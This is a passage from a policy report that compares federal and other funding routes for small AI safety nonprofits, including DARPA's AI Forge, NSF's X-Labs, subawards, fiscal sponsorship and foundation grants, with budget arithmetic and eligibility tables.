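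Open Philanthropy paid for part of the NSF programme and also made grants directly to AI safety organisations, so a small group could ask it for money without accepting federal rules. For a group that Open Philanthropy already supported, an NSF proposal would have been a lot of work for a small chance of a modest gain. Professors had more reason to apply, since they already knew NSF as a funder and their universities had staff to handle the award.

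Compliance costs may be part of the last two explanations, but the number of applicants and the fit with the call would have favoured universities anyway.

### AI Forge

AI Forge covers subjects closer to those of many small AI safety groups, so poor fit is a weaker explanation for their absence. The programme began with three: interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), control (making it reliably follow human intent) and adversarial robustness (making it withstand deliberate attack). Alignment researchers have worked for years on three of the research challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026): models whose training fails to capture what people intended, agents that recognise when they are being tested, and secure "sandboxes" for agents that may not be trustworthy.

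DARPA drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA lists no nonprofit research groups among the participants.

The eligibility rule is simple. Only US universities and military academies may lead an application, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that operates the programme's website. The two programmes compare as follows:

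| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lead | Universities and nonprofit research organisations | Universities and military academies |
| Applications per organisation | No limit | One |
| First submission | Full proposal with up to 15 pages on the project | Abstract of up to five pages, plus forms |
| Largest award, including overhead | $1.5 million over four years | $1.5 million over one year |
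| Computing | Part of the project's budget | Outside the main budget, with cloud access through the programme |

Small groups could apply to the programme whose application takes more work, but they are not eligible for AI Forge, which they would probably find easier to apply for. AI Forge teams present their projects at a "Pitch Day" after an initial selection, so an unsuccessful applicant may have to write only a five-page abstract.

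The limit of one abstract per university also spreads opportunities more evenly. Carnegie Mellon, with its many AI researchers, can submit no more than the University of North Georgia. The programme's forum is open to very small institutions, such as the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a graduate institute for computer science. Small universities are therefore eligible, but research nonprofits of any size are not.

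### Why DARPA chose universities

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, explained DARPA's reasons in the announcement *AI Forge* (2026). He called universities "engines of deep, foundational research" that also train future talent. He wants to combine their research with the large models and computing power of AI companies, because neither can easily do this work alone. DARPA also considers the problems underfunded because they offer companies no immediate profit.

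Training is the strongest of these reasons for preferring universities, since a small nonprofit does not produce doctoral graduates. The others apply nearly as well to nonprofits. A small AI safety group can do foundational research without expecting a profit, and it needs an AI company's models and computing at least as much as a university does. DARPA's announcement does not explain why a nonprofit could not lead a project alongside universities.

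DARPA doesn't normally impose this restriction either, since it gives universities less than a quarter of its research money. The restriction therefore looks like a choice made for this programme, perhaps because NSF is a partner, rather than the result of a general difficulty in paying other organisations.

Administrative capacity may still have influenced the choice. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request sent to universities in June 2026, asked about their research and facilities, and whether they had ever completed a subcontract with the government's terms within 30 days of selection. It also asked about agreements negotiated in advance, fast legal review and the ability to handle controlled or classified information. DARPA may have limited eligibility to universities partly because they have contract offices, but it does not give that as a reason, and its questions suggest that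 it doubted the universities' speed as well.

A small group might be able to agree to a contract faster than a university. Its director can read and sign one within a week, while a university's lawyers may spend months on publication rights. DARPA asked universities that could not meet the 30-day target to identify the terms that usually delayed them.

Universities had the staff to respond quickly. DARPA published its request on 1 June with a deadline of 22 June. It asked for one response per university, authorised by a vice president for research, a provost or someone equivalent, "to ensure administrative clarity". The University of Colorado Boulder, for example, collected information from its researchers for a single coordinated reply, according to its notice *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. A six-person group has no departments to coordinate and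 could have written its own reply in a few days, so without the eligibility rule this stage would not have been much of an obstacle.

### What would happen if small groups could lead

If AI Forge opened to small groups, compliance costs would become a factor again. A group that led a full $1.5 million project would probably need a single audit. The award would also double the group's budget for 12 months, after which the group might have to let researchers go.

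The programme's other conditions would affect small groups unevenly. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project, which is easier for someone at a research nonprofit than for a professor with courses to teach. Leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, so a group of four with two researchers on work visas would have only two people to choose from. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents. Funded teams must also meet basic cybersecurity requirements equivalent to Level 1 of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme.

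The small group's low overhead rate would give it a price advantage here too. If all direct costs carried overhead, a university with a 55% rate could spend about $968,000 of the $1.5 million on direct costs, while a nonprofit with a 15% rate could spend about $1.3 million. Tuition carries no overhead, so the difference would be smaller for a university project with many students. DARPA has still given up a possible saving of up to about $336,000 per project by leaving nonprofits out.

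The exclusion also denies small groups access to computing. Applicants estimate the computing and model credits they need, and these don't count towards the main budget. For a group that studies the largest AI models, that access could be worth as much as the cash.

### Partners, the administrator and the first awards

A small group may still be able to join a university's project. The rules allow subawards, consultants and industry partners if Riverside Research approves them, but exclude national laboratories and some other federally supported research centres. The group would have to find a university willing to include it. Each university can submit only one application per cycle, so a professor who wants an outside partner has to compete with colleagues who have other ideas for it.

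Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works on national security, administers the programme. It publishes the calls, collects the applications, negotiates the subcontracts and approves outside partners. A governing council chooses the winners. Riverside also wins its own research money. Riverside Research (2026) announced in October that it and Oklahoma State University would develop a radar sensor with DARPA funding.

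Nonprofits can therefore work with DARPA. Riverside, however, is an established contractor and has little in common with a group of six alignment researchers, though official statistics put both in the same category. If DARPA records its payments for AI Forge under Riverside, the nonprofit share of DARPA's research money could rise even though universities end up with much of that money.

AI Forge's website had not named any winners by November 2026. In August it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that by November the site had moved on to the research problems for a second cycle and had added AI assurance as a fourth subject. Adding AI assurance brings the programme even closer to what small groups do. DARPA originally expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, so the limit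 may also differ in later cycles.

### Named AI safety groups

FAR.AI, METR, Redwood Research, EleutherAI and Transluce are nonprofits that do research on AI safety or on understanding AI models. None of them appears among the first 11 projects NSF announced or the 129 institutions in the AI Forge forum.

The NSF list might not name a partner working under a university's award, so these groups' absence from it is weak evidence that they received no money from that round. They are absent from AI Forge because of the eligibility rule. Neither list covers contracts for testing AI systems, awards from other DARPA programmes, or money from IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. These groups could hold any of these.

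Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was also a small part of NSF's spending on related research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* puts NSF's programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI at around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for all AI research. To find out what the general programmes funded, the federation randomly sampled 100 grant abstracts a year from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by subject. It estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money went to trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6% and interpretability about 2%.

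The federation did not sort the grants by type of recipient, but another researcher could, because NSF's award database is public. The sample would be too small, though. Even if all 500 abstracts concerned AI, only about 75 would be on trustworthy AI, and nonprofits would hold about three of those at their usual 4.5% share. A useful count would need the full set of roughly 5,000 grants from which the sample came, and would have to separate AI safety from related subjects, since "trustworthy AI" includes fairness and privacy.

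### What an award list leaves out

Even a complete list of winners would not explain why small groups were missing from it. The number of awards they win depends on three things:

awards = eligible groups × share that apply × share of applicants that win

No small safety groups are eligible under AI Forge's rule, so compliance costs can't have affected who led its projects. In an open programme, paperwork, unpaid overhead, poor fit and private funding can all reduce the share of eligible groups that apply. An agency's preference for organisations with a track record reduces the share of applicants that win. The award list shows only the number of winners, which is the number of eligible groups multiplied by these two shares, and many combinations of the three give the same result.

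Suppose 30 small groups are eligible for a call, six apply, and each applicant has a 19% chance of winning. They would win about one award on average, but none 28% of the time. If lighter paperwork had brought in 12 applicants, they would have won about two awards on average and none 8% of the time. A list of recipients is therefore more likely to include no small groups when few of them apply. But the figures would be the same if the other six had stayed away because the subject didn't interest them or because a foundation had already funded their work.

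The 19% in this example is NSF's recent success rate, also used in the worked budget. In 2021, NSF funded 26% of proposals, making 11,344 new awards (NSF, *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest*, 2023). A small group applying today faces worse odds than when the flat overhead rate was lower, which may cancel some of the benefit of the higher rate. The lower odds could also mean fewer small groups on an award list, even though the compliance rules have become slightly easier.

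NSF publishes some information about applicants. According to the National Science Board's *New report details recent trends in NSF awards*, a digest gives success rates by directorate or office and describes the organisations that submitted proposals. Each directorate funds a wide range of subjects, so these figures can't show who applied to a particular AI safety call. NSF's online dashboard can also filter by type of institution. The types it describes include several kinds of university, industry, small businesses and individuals, but not nonprofits.

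OMB's blocked proposal to collect data on which types of recipient win awards would leave the same gap unless agencies also counted the applicants.

The most useful evidence is probably in NSF's own files. Reviewers wrote 197,242 assessments in 2025, between four and five per proposal, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request*. NSF could group all applicants who proposed AI safety work by type and size, then compare those with similar review scores. If small nonprofits won less often than universities with the same good scores, that would suggest a preference for established recipients. If they won equally often but submitted very few proposals, the explanation would have to be something that happened before they applied. NSF could publish these totals without identifying any unsuccessful applicant if it combined enough funding calls.

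## Routes that shift or avoid the grant rules

A small group can receive federal money without holding an ordinary grant if another organisation holds the award and passes on part of the work, or if the agency uses a funding instrument with lighter rules. If compliance costs keep small groups out of ordinary grants, we would expect more of them to apply for and win funding where those costs are lower.

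### Subawards and subcontracts

When a group works as a subrecipient under a university's award, the university submits the proposal, draws the money and reports to the agency. The group still needs salary records, separate accounts and evidence for each charge, because the Uniform Guidance applies the same cost principles to subrecipients. It must also send its final reports to the university within 90 days after the subaward ends, a month less than a recipient has to report to the agency.

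In the worked budget, the university could take over at most the SAM.gov registration, the annual report, the approvals and the job of keeping up with the rules. That would save the group about $4,400 of its $21,300 in fixed compliance costs. The group could save more on proposals. If a professor wrote most of each one and the group contributed 30 hours instead of 120, its yearly proposal costs would fall from $20,700 to about $5,200.

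The university charges overhead only on the first $50,000 of the subaward. At a 55% rate, this comes to $27,500, which is 12% of a $225,500 subaward (the size of the small award in the worked budget) but 55% of a $50,000 one. The agency pays this charge, but if the call caps the size of awards, the charge leaves less money for research. The university normally can't make the group accept less than the flat 15% rate for its own overhead.

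A group that takes a subaward from a university gives up a good deal of control. The university's lead researcher is responsible for the project, and the group has to go through the university to change its scope. If the agency ends the main award, the subaward normally ends too. The group also has to find a willing partner, and some programmes require further approval. AI Forge, for example, requires its administrator to approve outside partners.

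A subcontract from a defence contractor works in a similar way but can add procurement rules, including a requirement for a cybersecurity certificate. The contractor also keeps the relationship with the agency, which matters if the group later wants to apply alone.

A group can avoid most of the grant rules by selling a service. If it tests AI models for many customers and a university buys a test for its federal project, the Uniform Guidance treats the group as a contractor, and it can set a price that covers its full overhead. The classification depends on the substance of the work, whatever the agreement is called, so a group that helps design the study and shares responsibility for its results is a subrecipient.

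Recipients of federal grants have to report subawards of $30,000 or more, and the government publishes them on USAspending.gov. Researchers could check whether small AI safety groups appear there more often as subrecipients than as direct recipients. If they do, poor fit with the funded research is less likely to explain why they are missing from lists of direct awards. Eligibility rules, compliance costs and the agency's preference for known recipients could still explain it.

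### Fiscal sponsorship

A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that lets a project operate under its legal and tax status. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, offers this service alongside its policy research.

In the fullest form of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the staff, holds the award, runs the payroll and undergoes the single audit if one is required. The researchers still have to certify their time, justify purchases and write the technical reports. In a looser form, the group stays a separate organisation and the sponsor passes money to it. With a federal grant, this usually makes the group a subrecipient, so it keeps most of the duties that the sponsor might otherwise have taken on.

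Full sponsorship could suit independent researchers, since NSF tells them to affiliate with an eligible organisation. It would also give a one-person nonprofit someone to share control of its money with. Metcalfe did something similar for years by running federal grants through a larger institute.

Sponsors commonly charge a percentage of the money they handle. At an assumed 10%, the fee on an award of about $213,000 a year would equal the worked budget's entire fixed compliance cost. For smaller awards, sponsorship could be cheaper than building a compliance system, especially since the sponsor also takes over work such as payroll and tax filing. On the medium award of $732,500, the fee would be $73,250, more than three times the fixed compliance cost.

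The sponsor can't add its 10% fee to a federal grant on top of its overhead for the same work. At the flat 15% rate, the medium award would bring in $82,500 of overhead. After taking the equivalent of its fee, the sponsor would have $9,250 left to pass on for the project's rent and other shared costs.

Some sponsors refuse government grants. A sponsor that already spends $800,000 of federal money a year would cross the audit threshold if it took on even the small award, and the audit could cost more than the sponsor's fee. Sponsors are also liable for wrongly charged costs, which gives them a reason to restrict what a project does.

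The researchers give up final authority over their budget, their employment contracts and often their intellectual property, because the sponsor's board is legally responsible for all three. If they later set up their own nonprofit, the agency must approve transferring the award to it.

### Fixed amount awards

Under a fixed amount award, payment depends on results instead of actual spending, so the group avoids some record-keeping without putting another organisation in charge. It files no financial reports but must still keep its records and produce them for an audit. At the end, it certifies that it finished the work, and the agency can reduce the payment if it didn't.

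In the worked budget, this could remove the monthly checks of federal accounts, the timekeeping software and the compliance work that grows with spending. These items make up about $21,000 of the $34,300 total for the medium award and about $12,000 of the $25,300 total for the small one. The actual saving would be lower because a careful group would keep some records anyway. The group would still pay the same amount for registration, policies, proposals and any overhead the agreed price left out.

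Under a fixed amount award, the group also takes on the risk of overruns. Suppose it agrees to test a set of AI models for $200,000, and a new model needs $30,000 more computing than planned. Under a cost-reimbursement grant, it could move money from another part of the budget and claim its allowable costs up to the ceiling, but under a fixed amount award it has to deliver the agreed tests for $200,000. That risk is manageable for a defined set of tests but much harder to manage for open-ended research, where nobody knows at the start which experiments will work.

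A university can pass money on in the same way. Current rules let it make fixed amount subawards of up to $500,000 if the agency approves, and that would cover most of the work a six-person group is likely to do for a partner. These subawards probably carry the lightest compliance burden of any grant money available to a small group, though OMB's blocked rewrite of the rules would abolish most of them.

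### NSF X-Labs and who can apply

Other transactions go further because they avoid both the grant rules and the procurement rules. NSF's X-Labs initiative uses them to fund independent research teams. According to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough*, NSF announced the initiative on 14 May 2026 and plans to spend $1.5 billion on it over ten years.

NSF (2026) explained in a webinar that Congress gave it this authority in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for activities connected with its technology directorate. Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that an NSF official said the exemption from the grant rules would reduce administrative burden.

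Any responsible domestic entity can apply to NSF X-Labs, and the lead organisation signs a single agreement with NSF. It must first register in SAM.gov, as it would for a grant. Each organisation can lead at most two proposals per topic, according to *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, the University of Colorado Boulder's summary for its researchers.

The written proposal can be at most eight pages. NSF then invites the best teams to give an oral presentation, for which they prepare slides, a budget, a milestone plan and letters from partners. Invited teams have only about 48 hours to submit disclosure forms for their senior people, so a small group would be wise to prepare these forms before it hears whether it has been invited.

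The money comes in phases:

- **Phase 0** pays up to $1.5 million for planning and early work. NSF's general call allowed 9 to 12 months, and the first topics set 9.
- **Phase 1** pays $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, to teams that NSF selects from Phase 0.
- **Phase 2** continues the funding for teams that perform well.

To enter Phase 1, a team must show it is independent of any parent institution. It must control its own spending, research direction, hiring and intellectual property, and it can't share a board with a parent. NSF expects teams to make decisions "in days not weeks". A small nonprofit with its own board already meets most of these conditions. A university team has to negotiate them with its university or leave, and a project with a full fiscal sponsor would probably have to do the same.

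NSF softened the test in June. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that it is now an "assessment" without firm cutoffs, and that a team could satisfy every listed factor and still have a problem NSF hadn't listed. This helps universities that want to host a team but makes the outcome harder for any applicant to predict.

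Universities are still interested. The University of Colorado Boulder, for example, runs an internal competition for its two places and helps researchers find partners. NSF allows a university to host a team during Phase 0, or throughout if the team has enough autonomy. A university grants office can therefore still help an applicant even when the grant rules don't apply.

Some rules are stricter than those for an ordinary NSF grant. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including dual citizens, can't be senior members of a team, though they can fill other roles. Senior members must also work full-time for the team from the start of Phase 1. A small nonprofit's researchers probably already do, but a professor would need leave from teaching.

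### Payment after results

NSF pays X-Labs teams only after they complete a milestone and NSF accepts it. A team doesn't have to prove what each experiment cost, but it needs enough money to finish the work before NSF pays for it.

Suppose the group in the worked budget won the full $1.5 million for a nine-month Phase 0 and spent it evenly, at about $167,000 a month. With quarterly milestones and 45 days for acceptance and payment, it would spend $750,000, half its ordinary yearly budget, before the first payment arrived. An ordinary grant with the same 45-day delay would tie up $250,000. At 8% interest, borrowing would cost about $30,000 with milestone payments and $15,000 with the grant.

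Some of these terms are negotiable. A kickoff meeting in the first month is a compulsory milestone, so a group could ask for a payment with it, although NSF wants quarterly payments. The group could also request less money. A $450,000 project would require $225,000 before the first payment, which a group with a few months of reserves might manage. Stony Brook University's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* notes that teams don't have to share the cost of Phase 0, but a team that can't cover its expenses until the first payment still needs a donor or a lender.

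During Phase 0, each team still has to write plans for data, intellectual property, research security and governance, along with a milestone plan and three alternative budgets for Phase 1. Most of this is new work for a small group, but the documents count as milestones, so NSF pays the team to prepare for the larger award. A first-time grant applicant pays for its own setup and recovers some of it through overhead.

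Phase 1 carries a bigger risk. NSF pays partly for regular reports and partly for technical progress, and says the progress payments should be substantially larger. It expects even good teams to miss some technical milestones. If 70% of a $10 million award were tied to progress (an assumed share), a team that missed a quarter of its progress milestones would lose $1.75 million, more than the six-person group's yearly budget.

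A group that reached Phase 1 would no longer be small, since even the minimum of $10 million a year is nearly seven times the budget of the group in the example. Spread evenly, the $1.5 billion would support between 3 and 15 teams at a time. X-Labs therefore offers small nonprofits a way to become large, but it can't replace a programme of ordinary-sized awards.

### Topics and teams

None of the five X-Labs topics covers AI safety. The first two, quantum systems and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, opened in May. In September NSF added the last three topics for 2026: AI for physical systems, the link between biological sequences and their functions, and energy-efficient computing.

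AI for physical systems is the closest topic. Its suggested missions include robot swarms, AI that works without a network connection, and training data that prepares machines for unpredictable conditions and contact with people. A group that studies how robots fail around people might fit, but one that studies deception in language models would not. The topic on instruments is no better, because NSF excludes software that isn't built into an instrument.

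The general conditions would exclude much alignment research even under a more suitable topic. NSF wants a "platform technology", meaning a tool that others can use to create new products or fields of research, and it expects more than papers and datasets. A widely usable method for reading a model's internal reasoning might qualify. NSF won't fund technologies that already attract substantial private investment. It also won't fund projects that mainly build testbeds, which could rule out an environment for testing AI agents.

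Future X-Labs topics may be different. NSF asked the public for suggestions in September, with replies due by the end of October. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, helped set up the government's centre for AI standards (Ruiz, 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*), so he knows the subject, but NSF may not choose it.

NSF's programme page listed no selected teams in early December 2026. Phase 0 for the quantum topic was due to begin that month, about five months after the July proposal deadline. Applicants therefore waited almost as long as the six months NSF advises them to allow for a grant. Written proposals on AI for physical systems are due on 7 January 2027.

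NSF has not yet named the teams, but the list will be short. In December 2025 it planned two to four teams per topic for the first phase and one or two afterwards, though by July it no longer gave a number. Even 20 teams across five topics would be too few to measure how lighter rules affect small nonprofits in general. The list of applicants would be more informative, because if many were nonprofits that had never applied for an NSF grant, the lighter rules probably attracted them, although the large sums could have too.

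### What the Pentagon's experience suggests

The Pentagon has used other transactions for much longer, since 1989. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined them several times, looking mostly at agreements to develop prototypes. Spending on these grew from $1.4 billion in the 2016 financial year to $3.7 billion in 2018, and nearly 90% of the transactions involved companies outside the usual defence industry, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

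*Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centres, argues that flexible terms lower the barriers to entry for such companies. The figure of nearly 90% fits that argument, but it is partly a result of the law. The Pentagon can generally use a prototype agreement only if a nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part, the participants are small businesses, or the participants share the cost. A traditional contractor can therefore lead a project and qualify by bringing in a nontraditional one.

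This rule could help a small AI safety nonprofit, because a large contractor might want it as a partner. It also makes the share of agreements that include a newcomer weak evidence of who gets most of the money or directs the work.

A technology company of any size can qualify as "nontraditional", because the legal definition depends mainly on whether the company has recently held defence contracts under the government's full cost-accounting standards. k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transactions worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Lighter terms may have helped attract those companies, though they did not lack accounting staff.

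DARPA has been able to use other transactions for decades, yet nonprofits received only 5.7% of its research money in 2025, compared with 4.5% at NSF. The difference might have been larger if the type of award agreement were the main obstacle for nonprofits. But the comparison is rough, because DARPA also uses ordinary contracts and grants, and its total for nonprofits includes established contractors such as Riverside Research.

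### Objections to other transactions

Other transactions make it harder for outsiders to trace where the money goes. Most of the Pentagon's agreements in recent years went through consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits that specialise in one technology. Consortia accounted for $24 billion of prototype work between the 2019 and 2021 financial years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency, per GAO* (2022). GAO found in its 2022 review that the Pentagon had not systematically tracked which consortia received the awards.

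Small groups are especially affected when there is no record of how much each member received, because nobody can tell whether a consortium spread the work among newcomers or mostly paid its largest members. A consortium also resembles a subaward in some ways, since a small member depends on whoever manages the competition.

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon still didn't track information it would need to judge whether the agreements worked as intended. So after more than 35 years, there is good evidence that other transactions can bring in new companies, but much weaker evidence about whether they get the government better technology.

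Pentagon officials also told GAO that they have less insight into contractors' costs under these agreements than under standard contracts, and many switch to standard contracts when a prototype goes into production. GAO explains that officials write the terms of each agreement themselves, so the government's protection depends on their skill. HSToday's *Defense Department's Use of OTAs Has Spiked Significantly, GAO Finds* reports that an earlier GAO review found that two of the 11 agreements it examined were awarded without the proper review.

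Milestone payments partly answer this objection. An agency that pays only for accepted results has less need to check timesheets, and a team that wastes money loses its own. But the agency still has to know whether the price was fair, and it won't learn from a milestone that a group charged $500,000 for a result that cost $200,000. Milestone payments also work badly when officials can't easily judge the result, as with a claim that a new training method makes an AI model more honest.

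Customised terms can also favour applicants with good lawyers. A standard NSF grant leaves little to negotiate, so a director can learn its terms from NSF's guide or from another recipient. An X-Labs team negotiates milestones, payments and intellectual property, so its legal costs may rise even as its compliance costs fall. A university or contractor has more experience of such negotiations than a small group does.

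Pierre Azoulay criticises X-Labs in an essay in *Science* that Pacheco-Torgal (2026) summarises. Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time, but argues that large independent institutes would develop their own hierarchies and bureaucracies and could concentrate power and patronage. Grants let a researcher change institutions and seek money from several sources.

That argument has some merit for small AI safety groups. If NSF gave one nonprofit $20 million a year for alignment research, the field might gain a strong laboratory but become less independent, because researchers who disagreed with the laboratory's leaders would have fewer alternatives. The same sum could fund 75 grants of about $267,000 a year.

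The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) replies that X-Labs takes only about 2% of NSF's research budget and adds to grants without replacing them. It also cites discoveries by focused research organisations, independent teams that philanthropists fund to solve a single problem. The examples are encouraging, but they were chosen to defend the programme and don't show how often such teams fail.

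Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, whose proposal for 25 laboratories helped inspire the programme, acknowledges that NSF has to pick the right teams and oversee them without getting in their way. Watney wants NSF to treat X-Labs as an experiment that can fail, and to collect data to test whether it does better than ordinary grants.

### British public funders

Public funders abroad can pay small American groups without applying the Uniform Guidance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project with money from other public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The project's 2025 call accepted applicants from other countries and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on alignment and control, with cloud computing also available.

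The British grants fit small AI safety groups much better than X-Labs does, in both subject and scale. The smallest was worth roughly $65,000, close to the $54,000 a year at which a group's first US federal award breaks even in the worked budget. A British grant of that size is worth having only if it comes with much lighter duties than an NSF award.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, also has an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI. It can fund companies, nonprofits and individuals as well as universities. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information law and the usual public purchasing rules, so it raises the same transparency concern as "other transaction" agreements in the United States.

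These programmes would be a useful comparison with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because all of them use public money for AI safety. If American nonprofits that never applied to NSF applied to the Alignment Project and won, a general reluctance to take government money could not explain their absence from NSF's list. The difference in subject could still explain it, since the Alignment Project is specifically for alignment research, while NSF's call required formal definitions of safety for whole systems.

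### Private funders

Philanthropic funders ask for much less at the start. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research began with a 300-word expression of interest, which a researcher could write in an afternoon. NSF estimates that a full proposal takes 120 hours. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants related to AI safety and supports individual researchers, whom NSF generally excludes.

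A group has to compare a foundation's whole budget with a federal one, not just the overhead rates, because the foundation may let a nonprofit list rent, accounting and management as direct costs. For the group in the worked budget, a foundation that covered all those items directly and added 10% would pay more than NSF at 15%, while one that refused to pay for them at all would pay less.

Private grants usually require a short progress report and don't subject the group to the single audit or the False Claims Act. If a project changes direction, the director can often settle this with one email to the funder.

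Foundation grants with lighter terms leave more to the funder's judgement. A programme officer who knows a group's founders may approve a grant quickly, while an equally good group without connections may never be seriously considered. NSF publishes its criteria and sends proposals to outside reviewers, which gives an unknown applicant some protection. A group that depends on one foundation can also lose its funding when the foundation changes its strategy, with no right to a hearing.

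The share of philanthropic grants that goes to small nonprofits is an unreliable guide to what lighter rules would do at NSF. Philanthropists helped found some of these nonprofits and chose them partly because they wanted alternatives to universities. A high share could reflect those preferences, the subject of the research or the simpler paperwork.

### What else differs between the programmes

X-Labs and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems come from the same agency, but they differ in much more than their rules on costs:

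| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Grant | Other transaction |
| Who may lead | Universities and nonprofit research organisations | Any responsible domestic entity |
| Subject | Safety of AI systems that learn | Five topics, none on AI safety |
| Largest award | $1.5 million over four years | $1.5 million for Phase 0, then up to $50 million a year |
| Payment | Repays allowable costs | Follows accepted milestones |
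| Independence from a university | Not required | Required by Phase 1 |
| Main result | Research findings | A technology that others can build on |

If the first X-Labs teams include no small AI safety groups, the topics will be enough to explain their absence. If small nonprofits from other fields do well, the reason could be the independence requirement, which directly disadvantages universities.

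NSF could learn which terms small groups prefer by offering $250,000 a year for AI safety research and letting each applicant choose between a cost-reimbursement grant and a fixed amount award. To learn whether the lighter terms of a fixed amount award attract new applicants, NSF would have to offer only the grant in some rounds and only the fixed amount award in others, then compare who applied.
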